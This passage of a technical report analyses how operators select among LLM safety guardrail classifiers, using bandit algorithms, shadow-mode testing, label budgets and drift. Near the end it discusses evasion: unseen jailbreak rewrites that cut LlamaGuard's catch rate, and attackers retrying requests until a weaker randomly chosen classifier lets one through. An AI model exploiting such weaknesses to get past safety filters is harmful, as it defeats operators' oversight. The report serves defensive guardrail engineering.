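Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a representation based on size alone will place them too close together. A better representation would put them far apart, and the agent only needs to be able to measure distances in it. For adversarial text, however, a representation that reliably separates dangerous requests from similar-looking harmless ones would already solve most of the classification problem. Plaut and colleagues also acknowledge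 that their algorithm needs perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has achieved.

The stricter approach suits harms for which the operator can't accept even one expected miss, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or with an attack on critical infrastructure. Some irreversible harms don't need it. A scam victim may never recover the money, but an operator can still decide how many such misses it would accept to avoid a given number of false alarms, so a penalty for each miss or a limit on the harm rate makes sense.

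Choosing the best candidate doesn't provide that level of protection. Suppose one request in 100,000 belongs to such a category, and the candidates miss these requests at their usual rates. Over a million requests, the chance of at least one miss is about 53% for Gemma, 93% for Qwen and 99.6% for OLMo. Only about ten of those million requests would belong to the category, too few to compare the candidates. An operator would do better to take this category out of the selector's control and give it a fixed, very strict filter, with human review of uncertain cases. The selector can then choose among candidates for the harms to which the operator can assign a numerical penalty or a limit.

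## Testing candidates before they make live decisions

The trials described so far do harm because the selector learns about a candidate only by letting it make live decisions. Doctors face the same restriction because a patient takes one treatment and nobody sees what another would have done. With classifiers, however, any number can process the same request while only one decides what happens to it.

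### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an operator runs candidates on live traffic and records their decisions without acting on them:

1. The default classifier reads a request, and its decision takes effect.
2. The other candidates read the same request, and the system stores what each would have decided.
3. Reviewers establish the true label for a sample of requests.
4. Each label scores every candidate, whichever one was live.

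The doubly optimistic rule took about 1,400 live decisions and 37 misses to rule out OLMo. If OLMo runs in shadow mode while Gemma, the default, makes the live decisions, OLMo can be tested on the same 1,400 cases without its misses letting anything through.

Shadow mode also needs fewer labels to compare classifiers. In separate live trials at λ = 10, Qwen and Gemma each needed about 16,000 labelled requests, or 32,000 in total, for the gap between them to reach twice its standard error. When both classify the same requests, chance differences in the traffic affect them equally. About 15,000 labels are then enough if their errors are unrelated among the harmful requests and among the benign ones, and about 8,700 if their errors overlap as much as possible.

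Shadow mode can reveal faults that a small test set misses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automated monitor for the output of an AI agent. On the monitor's first day in shadow mode, one of its rules flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten content sources as suspicious repetition. The offline test, which had only four clean cases, had missed the problem. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. This is good evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the monitor can detect real problems, because one that never detects anything would also raise no alarms.

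### What a flag rate measures

Without labels, an operator learns only how often each candidate would have blocked something. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous-generation system checks prompts and answers separately. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. The other two use the two-stage screening described earlier, and the final one uses a simple probe of the protected model's internal activations for the first check.

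Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its flag rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.38% in the 2025 paper on the original system. They define this rate as the share of queries refused. Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it counts refusals of harmless and harmful queries together, so false alarms were at most 0.05% of all queries.

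The comparison with 0.38% also exaggerates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073% of production queries. The final system refused about a third less than that, compared with the 87% drop implied by the headline figures. The paper is inconsistent about where these rates come from, because a figure caption attributes them to the first week after deployment.

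Cunningham and colleagues looked for misses by paying people to attack each system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
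| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The two systems with the lowest refusal rates had higher vulnerability rates than the final one, so an operator choosing by flag rate alone would have rejected the system that did best against attackers. However, the attack results are too sparse to rank the systems reliably. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. The systems also protected different models, so the table doesn't compare them on the same requests.

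### What full information is worth

A learner has full information if it sees the loss of every option in each round, and bandit feedback if it sees only the loss of the option it used. Running candidates in shadow mode on labelled requests provides full information, which matters most to an operator who wants to do almost as well as a trusted default while still finding something better.

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proves that the two aims conflict under bandit feedback. Suppose another candidate is either better or worse than the default by ε per request. Because results are noisy, the learner needs about 1/ε² trials to find out which. If the candidate is worse, those trials lose about 1/ε in total. A learner that may lose at most B to the default therefore can't afford to investigate differences much smaller than 1/B. If such a candidate is in fact better,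 ignoring it loses about T/B over T requests. With K − 1 other candidates sharing the allowance, worst-case regret against at least one of them is at least of the order of

(K − 1) · T / B

With three candidates and a million requests, if regret against the default is limited to 100, regret against another candidate can reach about 20,000, ignoring constants. If that limit stays constant as traffic grows, worst-case regret against every other candidate grows linearly with traffic.

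The argument holds only if trying a classifier incurs a loss, which it doesn't in shadow mode. Lattimore notes that with full information, a learner can have constant regret against one chosen option while increasing its regret against the others very little.

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, present an algorithm called COMPASS-Hedge that does nearly this without knowing whether the traffic is stable. It builds on Hedge, a standard method that picks candidates at random and gives less weight to those with higher past losses. COMPASS-Hedge follows Hedge with probability α and uses the default otherwise. It adjusts α as follows:

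- It keeps a working estimate R of Hedge's own regret, and starts with α at about 1/R.
- When the default's loss since the last restart exceeds the best candidate's by more than 2R, it roughly doubles α and restarts Hedge.
- If Hedge's regret exceeds R, it at least doubles R and returns to a small α.

Each increase in α begins a new phase. In phase k, the mixture can lose at most 2^(k−1) to the default. To leave phase k, it must have gained at least 2^(k−1) − 2 on the default. By the tenth phase it could lose 512, but the first nine phases have already gained it at least 493, so the net loss is at most 19. Over the whole run, regret against the default grows no faster than (log T)². Regret against the best candidate is at most of the order of

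- √(T · log K) · (log T)² when the traffic changes in ways that react only weakly to the learner;
- (log K) · (log T)² / Δ when the mix of traffic is fixed and the best candidate leads by Δ.

In the running example at λ = 10, with Gemma as the default and all constants set to one, the first guarantee limits the extra loss over a million requests to about 1,900 false alarms, which is small compared with Gemma's own loss of 296,000. The guarantee against the best candidate is useless here, because it comes to about 956,000 for a fixed mix, while keeping Gemma has a regret of 22,000. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra logarithms to not knowing in advance how much regret to expect. A version built only for the worst case can avoid them, which would lower the bound to about 10,500.

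COMPASS-Hedge minimises a total loss, so like any such method, it sets no limit on misses. At λ = 10, it would move from Gemma towards Qwen, which would eventually more than triple the number of misses while still meeting its guarantee.

Content moderation is one of the paper's motivating examples. A strict filter is the default, and when a moderator labels an audited item, that one label is enough to score every classifier on it. However, the theorem requires losses for every item, not just the audited ones, and the experiments use stock prices and a two-player game.

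### Choosing which requests to label

The operator can see all the candidates' decisions before paying for a label. If they all agree, the label can't change their ranking, so reviewers can skip the item. Karimi, Gürel and colleagues (2020), in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, turn this idea into an algorithm called Model Picker. It gives each candidate a weight based on its record. If the candidates that flag an item have a combined weight of w, it asks for the label with probability

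w · (1 − w)

subject to a small minimum whenever they disagree. Suppose the weights are 60% for Qwen, 30% for Gemma and 10% for OLMo. If only Gemma flags an item, Model Picker requests the label 21% of the time. If only OLMo does, the figure is 9%, because OLMo is already unlikely to be the best. As in an audit, each error counts in inverse proportion to the chance of requesting its label.

Model Picker's regret is at most 2√(2T · log K), which is within a constant factor of the best possible when every item is labelled. If a fixed share q of items is labelled instead, the bound is √(2T · log K / q), which grows as q falls. When the mix of traffic is fixed, the number of labels Model Picker needs grows only like √T. If the traffic can change arbitrarily, the bound on labels also includes up to twice the number of mistakes the best candidate makes. If that candidate is wrong on 12% of a million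 requests, which is OLMo's error rate, this could add 240,000 labels.

In one experiment, Model Picker found the best of 102 image classifiers with 90% confidence after labelling 13% of the images. A later method, from *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024), selects items from an unlabelled pool and cut labelling by up to 94% compared with the strongest alternative. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) also uses agreement among the candidates, and needed more than 70% fewer labels than the previous best method. When no single classifier is best on every input, the method in *Cost-Effective Online Contextual Model Selection* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) learns which one to use for each.

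In the running example, Qwen and Gemma disagree on 12% of requests if their errors overlap as much as possible, and on 34% if the errors are unrelated. Comparing them takes 8,700 to 15,000 labels, but labelling only the requests they disagree on would reduce this to between 1,100 and 5,100. Model Picker's guarantees don't directly apply here, because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

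Disagreements can't establish a harm rate, though. If Qwen misses everything that Gemma misses, the labels will show the 9.3 harmful items per 1,000 requests that only Qwen misses, but not the 3.75 that both miss. An operator who took 9.3 as Qwen's harm rate would wrongly conclude that it meets the limit of 10.

Uber's procedure for its customer-facing agents avoids this mistake. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) warn that disagreements between a shadow policy and the live one are not error rates. For unlabelled traffic, a stronger model judges each interaction without seeing the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then check the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. A new policy must also pass tests on curated examples and known attacks before it enters shadow mode.

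### Certifying candidates first

Shadow labels can also determine which candidates a selector is allowed to use. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) similarly restricts the actions available to teams of learning agents before they choose. In its simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. A shield that assumes nothing about the other agent must forbid both from choosing 1. If one agent is bound to choose 0, the other can safely choose 1, which may earn the team more.

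Before learning starts, software checks many such sets of commitments and keeps only those it can prove safe. A confidence-bound bandit algorithm then tries the remaining sets in blocks of episodes and favours those that have recently produced the most reward. Because every remaining set is safe and switches happen only between episodes, the algorithm can't break the safety rule, however badly it chooses. Adalat and colleagues don't prove that the algorithm finds the best set, and it can't find that set if the software failed to certify it.

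Nobody can prove that a guardrail is safe in this sense, but an operator can use a statistical test instead. A candidate passes once the upper confidence bound on its harm rate, calculated from shadow labels, is within the limit. At a limit of 0.01, only Gemma should ever pass, so the selector has no choice to make. At a limit of 0.02 and the confidence level used earlier, Qwen would also pass after about 9,800 labelled requests. An ordinary selector could then divide traffic between the two in any way and stay within the limit, as long as both bounds hold and the traffic resembles the test traffic.

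### What shadow mode can't test

Running several classifiers on all traffic can be expensive. According to Anthropic, the original Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, so running two such candidates in shadow mode would add nearly half. The final system adds about 1%. An operator can also reduce the cost by running shadow candidates only on the requests that reviewers will label. The operator then can't search all traffic for disagreements, but Pal and colleagues also run shadow policies on only a sample.

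The scarcity of harmful examples is a harder problem. To show with 95% confidence that a candidate's harm rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to label about 300,000 ordinary requests and find no misses. Staged attacks supply harmful examples faster, but their success rate per attempt doesn't measure the harm rate on real traffic.

The default classifier also determines which cases the other classifiers can be tested on. When it blocks a prompt, the model doesn't answer, so a candidate that classifies answers has no input. With Gemma screening prompts in the running example, only about four of the 50 harmful requests in every 1,000 would reach the model. An output guard in shadow mode would therefore be tested on less than a tenth of the harmful requests, and only on those Gemma missed. The operator could have the model answer blocked prompts without showing anyone the result.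 This works for text, but an agent can't make a payment or cancel a booking just to produce test data.

Users' later requests depend on the live decision too. If Gemma blocks a question, the user may rephrase it or leave. Qwen might have allowed the question, and the user might then have asked a follow-up. Shadow mode records how Qwen would classify the rephrased question, but not the conversation that would have followed if Qwen had allowed the original. The logs also don't show how attackers would respond to Qwen's weaknesses if it were live.

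### What is left for live trials

By the time a candidate goes live, the operator can already have good estimates of its error rates on current requests. The operator still needs the live trial to learn how people react to its decisions and whether the blocking system works in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound. Speed also matters, because a live guardrail delays the answer, which a shadow one need not do. In Uber's load tests, the slowest 1% of guardrail calls exceeded the 100-millisecond target once traffic reached 30 requests per second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends a limited live release after shadow mode, and full deployment only after the operator has tested monitoring and rollback.

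An operator can run the first live test without letting through more harmful requests than the default classifier already does. The default still blocks everything it normally would, and the new candidate can only block additional requests. This tests the candidate's blocking and shows how users respond to it, but it causes more false alarms.

Only a further trial can show what happens after the candidate passes requests that the default would have blocked. Shadow labels make that trial easier to limit. With 20,000 of them, Qwen's largest safe share at a limit of 0.01 is 45% at its first live decision, compared with 13.5% for an unknown candidate. The trial can be much smaller than that share allows, because user reactions are common and misses are rare. Sending 1,000 requests to Qwen would produce about 143 false alarms to learn from and about nine more misses than Gemma.

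## Changing traffic and attackers who adapt

Estimates from shadow mode and live trials apply to the traffic on which the operator collected them. Most of the guarantees so far assume that later traffic will be the same. Thompson sampling's logarithmic regret, the logarithmic number of unsafe uses, Conservative UCB's budget and the confidence bounds that certify a candidate all require fixed error rates and a fixed prevalence. The guarantees for COMPASS-Hedge and Model Picker are exceptions.

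Sellke and Valiant (2026) prove in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that Thompson sampling picks a suboptimal option at most twice as often, on average, as any other method. Their proof assumes that the options are independent and that each can change only when the learner uses it. A new kind of attack can violate both assumptions by weakening several classifiers at once, including those not in use.

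### How guardrail traffic changes

A shift in prevalence can change which candidate is best and can also invalidate a safety certificate. Qwen meets a harm limit of 0.02 at 5% prevalence, but not above about 7.7%. This is fairly easy to fix if the selector estimates miss rates and false-alarm rates separately, because it can re-estimate prevalence from recent labels and keep the rest of its evidence.

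New attacks change the miss rates themselves. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. When they rewrote the prompts using three attack methods it hadn't been trained on, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. At 5% prevalence, going from 72% to 12% would raise the harm rate from 0.014 to 0.044. The paper also reports that guardrails such as LlamaGuard fell from up to 95% to as low as 12% on unseen attacks, but the 95% is a published accuracy score and the 12% is the share of attack prompts caught, so the two aren't directly comparable.

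Developers retrain their classifiers as traffic and attacks change. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail that its developers update whenever live traffic reveals a new attack technique or a new category of harm. An updated guardrail is in effect a new candidate, and results from before the update may no longer reflect how well it performs.

### How a selector fails after a change

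Suppose Qwen has handled 500,000 labelled requests at λ = 10, with an average loss of 0.274. A new attack then raises Qwen's miss rate from 26% to 60% but doesn't affect Gemma. Qwen's loss on new requests is now 0.443, far above Gemma's 0.296. But Qwen's lifetime average stays below Gemma's for about another 74,000 requests. Over those requests, Qwen misses about 2,200 harmful items, while Gemma would miss 280. A higher audit rate throughout wouldn't shorten the delay, because it would increase the old and new labels in the same proportion.

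The opposite failure occurs when a rejected candidate becomes the best. Between request 100,000 and request 1,000,000, the doubly optimistic rule returns to OLMo only about 230 times, or once in 3,900 requests. If OLMo improved during that time, the selector would be unlikely to detect it.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that this is a general weakness of selectors that explore very little. Under mild conditions, and for some timing of the change,

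Regret with a change ≥ C · T / (regret without a change)

The proof divides the run into many periods. If a selector rarely tries an option, there must be a period in which it almost never does, and the option can become the best during that period without the selector detecting the change. A selector with logarithmic regret on stable traffic can therefore have regret on the order of T/log T after a change. No selector can keep regret below the order of √T in both cases.

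Their simulation shows the same failure. One option was best for the first 3,000 of 10,000 rounds, another for the next 2,000, and then the first again. UCB1 switched quickly after the first change because it had little evidence about the second option. After the second change, it took a very long time to return to the first.

### Forgetting old evidence

A selector can recover faster if it gives less weight to old labels. Discounting multiplies every count by a factor slightly below 1 after each request. With a factor of 0.9999, a label from 10,000 requests ago has about 37% of the weight of a new one. In Thompson sampling, discounting gradually widens the belief about an unused candidate until a favourable draw leads the selector to try it again. A sliding window drops old labels abruptly, using only those from the last W requests.

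For these methods, regret compares the selector with whichever candidate is best at each moment. With S abrupt changes, Garivier and Moulines bound the number of times that a sliding-window rule uses any given option when it isn't the best:

Wrong uses ≤ C · (T · log W)/W + S · W + (log W)²

The first term arises because the selector must test the option again in each of the T/W windows. The second term allows for up to W wrong decisions after each change, while old labels are still in the window. A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The best window length gives regret on the order of √(S · T · log T). According to *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023), discounting and several change-detection methods have similar bounds.

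To set the window length, the operator has to know roughly how many changes to expect. For four changes in a million requests at λ = 10, Garivier and Moulines' formula gives a window of about 37,000 requests. If every request is labelled, this is barely enough to distinguish Qwen from Gemma, which takes about 16,000 labels for each classifier. At an audit rate of 5%, the window contains fewer than 2,000 labels. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the regret bound becomes linear, because the selector never has a long stable period to benefit from what it has learned.

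### What forgetting costs in harm

A selector that discards its evidence against an unsafe candidate has to try it again. Under the doubly optimistic rule, excluding such a candidate takes about (log T)/d(ν‖τ) labelled uses over the whole run. With a sliding window, it takes about (log W)/d(ν‖τ) uses in every window. If W stays fixed, unsafe uses grow linearly with traffic. If the operator lengthens the window in proportion to √T, unsafe uses still grow at least as fast as √T.

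The table compares the two versions over a million requests, with a harm limit of 0.01, a window of 37,000 and immediate labels. The figures are this report's estimates for traffic that never changes.

| Candidate | Requests handled: all evidence kept | Requests handled: sliding window | Misses: all evidence kept | Misses: sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,400 | 28,000 | 37 | 770 |
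| Qwen2.5-7B | 32,000 | 663,000 | 420 | 8,700 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 966,000 | 308,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,100 | 10,600 |

With the window, the selector causes more misses than a single candidate exactly at the limit would. Most of the misses come from Qwen, because ruling it out takes two-thirds of every window.

Shadow mode avoids most of this harm because the operator can discard old labels without letting unsafe candidates make live decisions again, but it still needs enough recent labels.

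### Detecting changes and restarting

A selector can keep all its evidence until it detects a change, instead of forgetting continuously. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds two parts to an ordinary bandit algorithm. A schedule forces the selector to try every option from time to time, and a statistical test compares earlier results with later ones. If the difference is too large to be chance, the selector discards all its evidence and starts again. The forced trials are necessary because a good algorithm rarely uses the options it has rejected, so it would otherwise miss changes in them.

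Regret grows on the order of √(S · T), ignoring logarithmic factors, if the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart. At realistic scales, that spacing is hard to achieve. With three candidates and a million requests, the published schedule initially forces one trial of each candidate about every 661,000 requests. The test needs several results from before the first change, so the theorem can't apply to a run of a million requests.

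In the experiments, the test also used results from ordinary decisions, and the changes could be close together. The method had lower regret than its competitors across nine types of bandit problem, though its lead narrowed when changes were frequent. It also did well when conditions drifted slowly. When the drift was fast, a discounting method did better in two of three settings, but that method was given the true amount of variation.

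More frequent forced trials detect changes sooner but cause more harm. Giving OLMo 5% of traffic would provide 500 results in every 10,000 requests but cause about 1,350 misses per million requests, compared with 190 if Gemma handled the same share.

Scarce labels slow down detection too. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that can see the result of only B of its T decisions. They prove that its worst-case regret is at least on the order of

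K^(1/3) · V^(1/3) · T / B^(1/3)

Here V is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any option's average reward from one round to the next. With three candidates, a million requests and V = 1, the lower bound is about 14,000 if every request has a label and 53,000 if 2% do, ignoring constants. Halving the bound takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times on stable traffic. Li and Li also give a matching upper bound, but their algorithm extends the multi-scale restarts of an earlier method, MASTER. *DARLING* (2026) identifies an error in MASTER's regret proof and describes it as unlikely to have an easy fix, so the lower bound is safer to rely on.

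### Thompson sampling with a wrong model

Even on stable traffic, a selector can fail if none of the models it considers is correct. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling with two options and two models, each of which predicts the average reward of both options. The selector draws a model according to its current beliefs, uses the option with the higher predicted reward under that model, then updates its beliefs.

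Suppose a guardrail operator considers these two models of the candidates' losses:

| | Qwen's loss | Gemma's loss | Favoured candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.35 | Qwen |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.30 | Gemma |
| True losses at λ = 10 | 0.274 | 0.296 | Qwen |

The results are closer to model A's prediction when Qwen is live and closer to model B's when Gemma is live, so each model leads to results that support it. Dai and colleagues prove that the selector eventually settles on A or B, and early chance results help determine which. If it settles on B, it uses Gemma forever although Qwen is better, and regret grows linearly.

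If new attacks raise the true losses to 0.36 for Qwen and 0.34 for Gemma, using Qwen produces evidence for B and using Gemma produces evidence for A. The selector then keeps alternating between the two classifiers however many labels it collects, and regret again grows linearly. In the remaining case, one model fits better whichever classifier is in use, and the selector converges on that model. This guarantees a good choice only if the better-fitting model also favours the better classifier.

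These results apply to a selector that chooses among a few fixed models. A selector with a separate Beta distribution for each error rate can represent any fixed set of rates, so it doesn't have this problem on stable traffic. But it wrongly assumes that the rates never change, and Dai and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover that mistake.

### Adversarial bandits

Adversarial bandit theory assumes only that losses stay within a known range. An opponent could choose them to make the learner do as badly as possible. Algorithms such as EXP3 pick options at random, favouring those with lower estimated losses but always giving every option some chance of being picked. Regret is the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the single option that turns out best over the whole run. It grows on the order of √T, where T is the number of rounds.

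The learner has to choose at random, as in apple tasting. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) distinguishes an oblivious opponent, who sets losses without regard to the learner's choices, from an adaptive one, who reacts to them. A deterministic learner can't achieve sublinear regret against an adaptive opponent.

A version called EXP3.S tracks the best option through S changes. Garivier and Moulines quote its bound with explicit constants. For three candidates, four changes and a million requests at λ = 10, the bound is about 359,000, more than the 296,000 that using Gemma alone would lose on the original traffic.

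### When attackers respond to the selector

Regret against the best fixed candidate also leaves out how attackers would have behaved if that candidate had always been live. Suppose attackers discover that a permissive candidate is sometimes live, and their attempts raise the prevalence of harmful requests from 5% to 20%. Gemma would miss 15 harmful requests per 1,000 on this traffic, so a selector that also misses 15 and causes as many false alarms has no regret by the usual definition. But if Gemma had always been live, the attackers might have gone elsewhere, leaving prevalence at 5%, and Gemma would have missed only 3.75 per 1,000. In that case, regret would not include about 11,250 additional misses per million requests.

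*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) warns that an algorithm can achieve low regret by learning only "how to make its competitors look bad". It proposes policy regret, which compares the learner's results with those it would have had by using one option from the start, accounting for how the opponent would have responded. No bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret in general, because an opponent that remembers everything can punish the learner's first choice forever, as in the Heaven or Hell example.

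A guarantee is possible if the opponent has limited memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m policies, so its response settles once the learner has kept the same policy for m rounds. The 2012 paper uses the same idea, keeping each option for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory, to achieve policy regret on the order of T^(2/3).

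Using long blocks means running bad candidate guardrails for a long time. If attackers take a week to adapt, each trial has to last more than a week. At 10,000 requests a day, running OLMo for a week would let through about 1,900 harmful requests, compared with 260 for Gemma.

### Staying close to a default

Wu and colleagues also give an adversarial version of their conservative method. It adds a similar budget check to an adversarial bandit algorithm, and assumes in each check that the next decision will earn nothing. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most

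√(K · T) + K/(αμ₀)²

When rewards have fixed averages, the second term is K/(αμ₀). The penalty is larger here because the underlying algorithm may lose about √(K · t) in its first t rounds, while the default adds only αμ₀ · t to the budget. The budget covers this loss once t reaches about K/(αμ₀)². With a default reward of 0.5 and an allowed shortfall of 10%, the multiplier of K is 400 instead of 20. With the published constants, the penalty for three candidates and a million requests is tens of millions, so the bound guarantees nothing about regret. Wu and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm or proof could reduce the penalty.

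The method meets its reward requirement however the other candidates' rewards change, but only if it observes every reward and the default's reward stays fixed. A new attack on the default would break the second condition. If the default's reward fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the default would earn less than the required 0.45, and each return to it would use up budget instead of restoring it.

In *Prudent-Banker*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend their COMPASS-Hedge algorithm to delayed bandit feedback. Like COMPASS-Hedge, Prudent-Banker shifts weight from a trusted baseline to a learning algorithm only when the baseline is clearly worse in the observed results. It sets a higher threshold for this shift to allow for labels that have not yet arrived. If the total delay exceeds the current estimate, the algorithm raises the estimate and restarts.

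If D is the sum of all the delays, regret is at most on the order of √(T/δ) + √(D/δ), ignoring logarithmic factors. The extra loss compared with the baseline grows only like log D. No algorithm that stays this close to the baseline can do substantially better.

The baseline has to be a mix, though, with every candidate given a probability of at least δ, because Lattimore's result shows that no algorithm can have both constant regret against one fixed option and sublinear regret against the others. A baseline that uses Gemma for 98% of requests and the other two classifiers for 1% each has about 330 more misses per million requests than Gemma alone. With δ at 1% and an average delay of only ten requests, the delay allowance reaches about 890,000 over a million requests, so the selector could take most of the run to move away from a bad baseline.

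In simulations with 100 options and 50,000 rounds, Prudent-Banker stayed close to its baseline with and without delays. The simulated baseline strongly favoured the option that turned out best, but an operator couldn't know in advance which option that would be. The theory also assumes an oblivious opponent, so it allows for arbitrary shifts in traffic but not for attackers who change their behaviour in response to the selector.

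### Random choice and repeated attempts

Choosing candidates at random could make attacks harder to develop. An attacker who changes a blocked request and gets it through can't tell whether the change worked or a different candidate was live. However, the adversarial regret bounds don't show that random choice reduces successful attacks, because they compare the selector with a fixed candidate on the same sequence of requests.

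Random choice also lets an attacker retry until a weak candidate handles the request. Suppose Gemma handles 86.5% of traffic and OLMo 13.5%, and an attacker sends a request that Gemma always blocks and OLMo always passes. A single attempt has a 13.5% chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts does is 77%. With unlimited attempts, the mix reliably stops only what both candidates block. A traffic share that seems safe for independent requests may therefore be unsafe when attackers can retry.

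No published experiment appears to have measured which effect is stronger for live guardrails. Until there is evidence, an operator has little reason to count random choice as a defence. The operator can limit the damage from retries by assigning each account to one candidate, though an attacker with ten accounts would again have a 77% chance of success. If the selector instead chose a candidate separately for each request, suspending an account after three blocked attempts would reduce the chance of success per account to 35%.
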